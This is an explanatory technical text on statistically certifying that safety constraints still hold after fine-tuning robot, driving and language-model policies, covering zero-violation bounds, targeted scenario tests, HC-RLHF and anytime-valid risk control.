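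Style ratings usually cover too few episodes to show that a safety constraint still holds, and raters may not be looking for violations. *TrajHF* had annotators compare driving style in 199 scenes, and it did not measure collisions after fine-tuning for an aggressive style. Even if the annotators had checked every scene and found no collisions, the true rate could have been as high as 1.5%. A comfortable ride can also be less safe. *iPad* (2025) found that driving-planner checkpoints with better comfort scores tended to do worse in an interactive simulator, probably because many of the simulator's hazards required hard braking.

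Distance to a human driver's path can be misleading too. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) found that one planner's plans in simulation were closer to the human path in episodes that ended in a collision (median distance 1.2 metres) than in completed ones (2.0 metres). Adjusting the plans by a few centimetres raised the driving score by 16.5 points for this planner and 9.5 for another, although the second planner's plans moved slightly farther from the human path.

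Even a collision score can be a weak test of the constraint if the other cars replay a recording instead of reacting. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight planners on NAVSIM and in an interactive simulator. NAVSIM's collision term had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the interactive driving score, compared with 0.83 for its progress term. With only eight planners, a correlation of 0.45 could easily be chance. The interactive score also combines several penalties, so it is not a violation rate. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports collision rates separately for this reason.

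### How many clean episodes are enough

A test with no violations does not show that the violation rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

| Episodes, all without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
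| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first two rows are typical of tests on real robots. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, uses them to warn against drawing strong conclusions from a short run of successes. With one violation, engineers need about 4,700 episodes to support a limit of 0.1%, and with two they need about 6,300. They should fix the number of episodes in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes the bound invalid.

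A policy also has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. The first-stage delivery robot, which speeds in exactly 1 of 1,000 episodes, has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 episodes without speeding. A robot that speeds half as often has a 22% chance, and one that speeds a tenth as often has a 74% chance.

Detecting a change takes even more data. *Physical AI* calculates that it takes about 356 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise in violations from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 episodes per policy by the same kind of calculation. Testing both policies on the same scenarios can reduce this number if the policies tend to fail in the same ones.

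These figures assume independent episodes, but robot trials often share a setup or an operator. If the delivery robot makes 100 trips through each of 30 hallways, and whether it speeds depends mainly on the hallway, the effective sample size is closer to 30 than to 3,000.

For the rarest harms, no realistic amount of ordinary testing is enough. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they match a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to a RAND Corporation study described in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. The study, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide sufficient evidence of safety. Any fine-tuning also changes the policy, so miles driven by the old version are no longer direct evidence about the new one.

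### What targeted scenarios can and cannot estimate

Engineers can use fewer test runs by focusing on situations where violations are most likely. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates its tests of a robot's grasping policy near the boundary where the policy succeeds half the time. It then estimates the probability of failure for a given configuration.

Suppose someone steps out of a doorway in 1 of 100 episodes, and the delivery robot speeds only then. An overall limit of 0.1% of episodes then allows speeding in 10% of those encounters. About 30 encounters without speeding are enough to show with 95% confidence that the robot is within the limit, whereas testing on ordinary episodes would take about 3,000.

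The saving depends on knowing how common the encounters are, because

overall violation rate = sum of (frequency of each situation × violation rate in it).

Targeted tests estimate the violation rate in each situation but not how often that situation occurs. If people step out in 1 of 20 episodes, the same 30 clean encounters put an upper limit of 0.5% on the overall violation rate. Fine-tuning can also change the frequencies, for example by sending the robot past more doorways. Targeted tests also cannot find violations in situations that nobody thought to include, such as the loading bay. Engineers therefore need ordinary episodes from the fine-tuned policy too, to measure the frequencies and look for new situations.

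### High-Confidence RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* makes a safety test part of the training procedure for language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, limits the chance of releasing a model whose average cost exceeds a threshold τ to at most δ, which the researchers set at 10%. It works as follows:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a safety set. Training never uses answers to the safety set.
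2. Train a candidate model to be helpful, using a Lagrange multiplier to enforce a deliberately strict constraint: average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ. The margin K is larger when the batches or the safety set are small.
3. Generate answers to the m prompts in the safety set and score them with the learned cost model. Calculate an upper bound on the average cost, which is the sample average + t × standard deviation / √m. The value of t comes from Student's t-test and depends on δ.
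4. Release the candidate if the bound is no higher than τ. Otherwise, report "No Solution Found". The developers can then keep the earlier model.

The strict constraint makes the candidate more likely to pass. Training checks the cost many times on the same data, so a candidate that barely meets the limit on that data will often exceed it on new prompts.

The researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. By the formula above, no failures in 30 runs gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just below the promised 10%. But because every candidate was safe, the runs do not show whether the test would stop an unsafe one.

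In another experiment, they trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters once at each of five thresholds, from 0 to −12, holding back 4,000 prompts for the safety test. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o mini judged the HC-RLHF model more helpful than the Safe RLHF model on 55 and less helpful on 30. For harmlessness, the split was 46 to 29, which is close to what chance could produce.

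The 10% limits how often the procedure releases an unsafe model, but the share of released models that are unsafe can be higher. If every candidate were slightly over the threshold, up to one in ten would pass, and every released model would be unsafe.

The guarantee is also only as meaningful as the learned cost. HC-RLHF fits its cost model to comparisons alone, so a threshold of zero has no fixed meaning. The guarantee also depends on users sending the same mix of prompts as the test contains, but the paper acknowledges that harmful requests may become more common, or that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

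The t-test is also weak when violations are rare. Suppose engineers apply it to the delivery robot with a limit of 1 speeding episode in 10,000, and the robot speeds twice that often. A test of 4,000 episodes has a 45% chance of containing no speeding. If it contains none, the sample average and standard deviation are both zero, so the upper bound is zero and the robot passes. The robot therefore has a 45% chance of passing, even though δ is 10%. The paper also describes a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids this error but would need about 1.5 million clean episodes to support a 0.1% limit at 95% confidence. When each episode either contains a violation or doesn't, the exact binomial bound that GS and colleagues use needs only 3,000.

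### When the policy keeps changing

HC-RLHF tests one frozen model. If engineers keep fine-tuning and test every version, the chance that an unsafe version passes by luck grows. If five versions each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of speeding in any episode, there is a 23% chance that at least one completes its own 3,000-episode test without speeding.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) explains that the error budgets for successive accepted changes have to add up to the total risk the developers will accept. With a total of 5%, they could allow 2.5% for the first version and halve the budget for each new version. The tenth version would then need about 9,900 clean episodes to support a limit of 0.1%.

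Engineers can also use first-stage data to decide how far the new policy may depart from the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the new policy's costs by multiplying each recorded cost by the new policy's probability of the behaviour divided by the old policy's. After fine-tuning with a β of 0.1, each recorded speeding episode would count about 957 times, which correctly predicts speeding in 96% of episodes. The method then caps the new policy's probabilities at a multiple of the old ones and rescales them to add up to 1. It uses the data to choose the multiple, because rescaling can raise the probability of speeding above the capped value. For this robot, a cap of 2 would still allow speeding in 4.4% of episodes, because the fine-tuned policy gives so little probability to complying.

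The guarantee covers average risk, with a small allowance for how sensitive the chosen cap is to individual data points. It requires a safe starting policy, known action probabilities and a stable mix of situations. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) aims to meet the limit with high probability at each update, but its guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

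Anytime-valid risk control gives a guarantee that covers every round at once, so developers can check the results as often as they like. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, developed such a method for language models that continue to learn after deployment. An automatic verifier marks each answer as acceptable or not, and the system releases only answers whose confidence is high enough. For each possible confidence threshold, it keeps a running score that starts at 1. Whenever an answer meets the threshold, the system multiplies the score by

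1 − λ × (f − α).

Here f is 1 if the answer fails and 0 if it passes, α is the permitted failure rate, and λ is the size of a bet that the threshold is safe. The system must choose λ before it sees the result. If the threshold is unsafe, the score cannot grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. A score of 20 is therefore evidence at the 95% level that the threshold is safe. With several thresholds, each needs a higher score. The system uses the most permissive threshold that has reached its required score and releases nothing until one does.

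The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- Updates happen only between rounds, so the current answer's result cannot influence the policy that produced it.
- Requiring more confidence never raises the failure rate.
- A threshold that was safe does not become unsafe as the policy changes, apart from a limited drift that the developers allow for.
- The verifier is deterministic. The guarantee covers only the failures it detects.

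Preference fine-tuning can violate the assumption about drift, because a new reward can make the policy less safe at the same level of confidence. A variant discards all certificates at scheduled times and starts again, and each restart takes roughly 100 to 400 rounds. It still assumes limited drift between restarts.

Khosravi and Huo tested the method in five live fine-tuning runs with 10,300 rounds in total. The models learned from their own verified answers, not from a preference reward. The limit on the failure rate among released answers ranged from 15% to 40%. In 100 replays of the recorded results, the failure rate never exceeded the limit, and the system released at least half of the answers. When the researchers arranged test questions in deliberately difficult orders, the failure rate again stayed within the limit, but the system released nothing in 9 of 16 settings.

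A limit of 0.1% would be much harder to certify. The required number of clean answers depends on the size of the bet, here for one threshold at 95% confidence:

| Bet | Clean answers needed | Effect of one failure on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Largest the theory allows | 3,000 | Falls to zero permanently |
| Half as large | 6,000 | Halves |
| The published betting rule | 3 million | Falls by 0.1% |

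With the largest bet, the test needs as many clean answers as the ordinary test but cannot recover from a single failure. With half that bet, a failure raises the number of clean answers needed by about 1,400. The published rule sets very small bets when the permitted failure rate is low, so developers with a strict limit would need a different rule.
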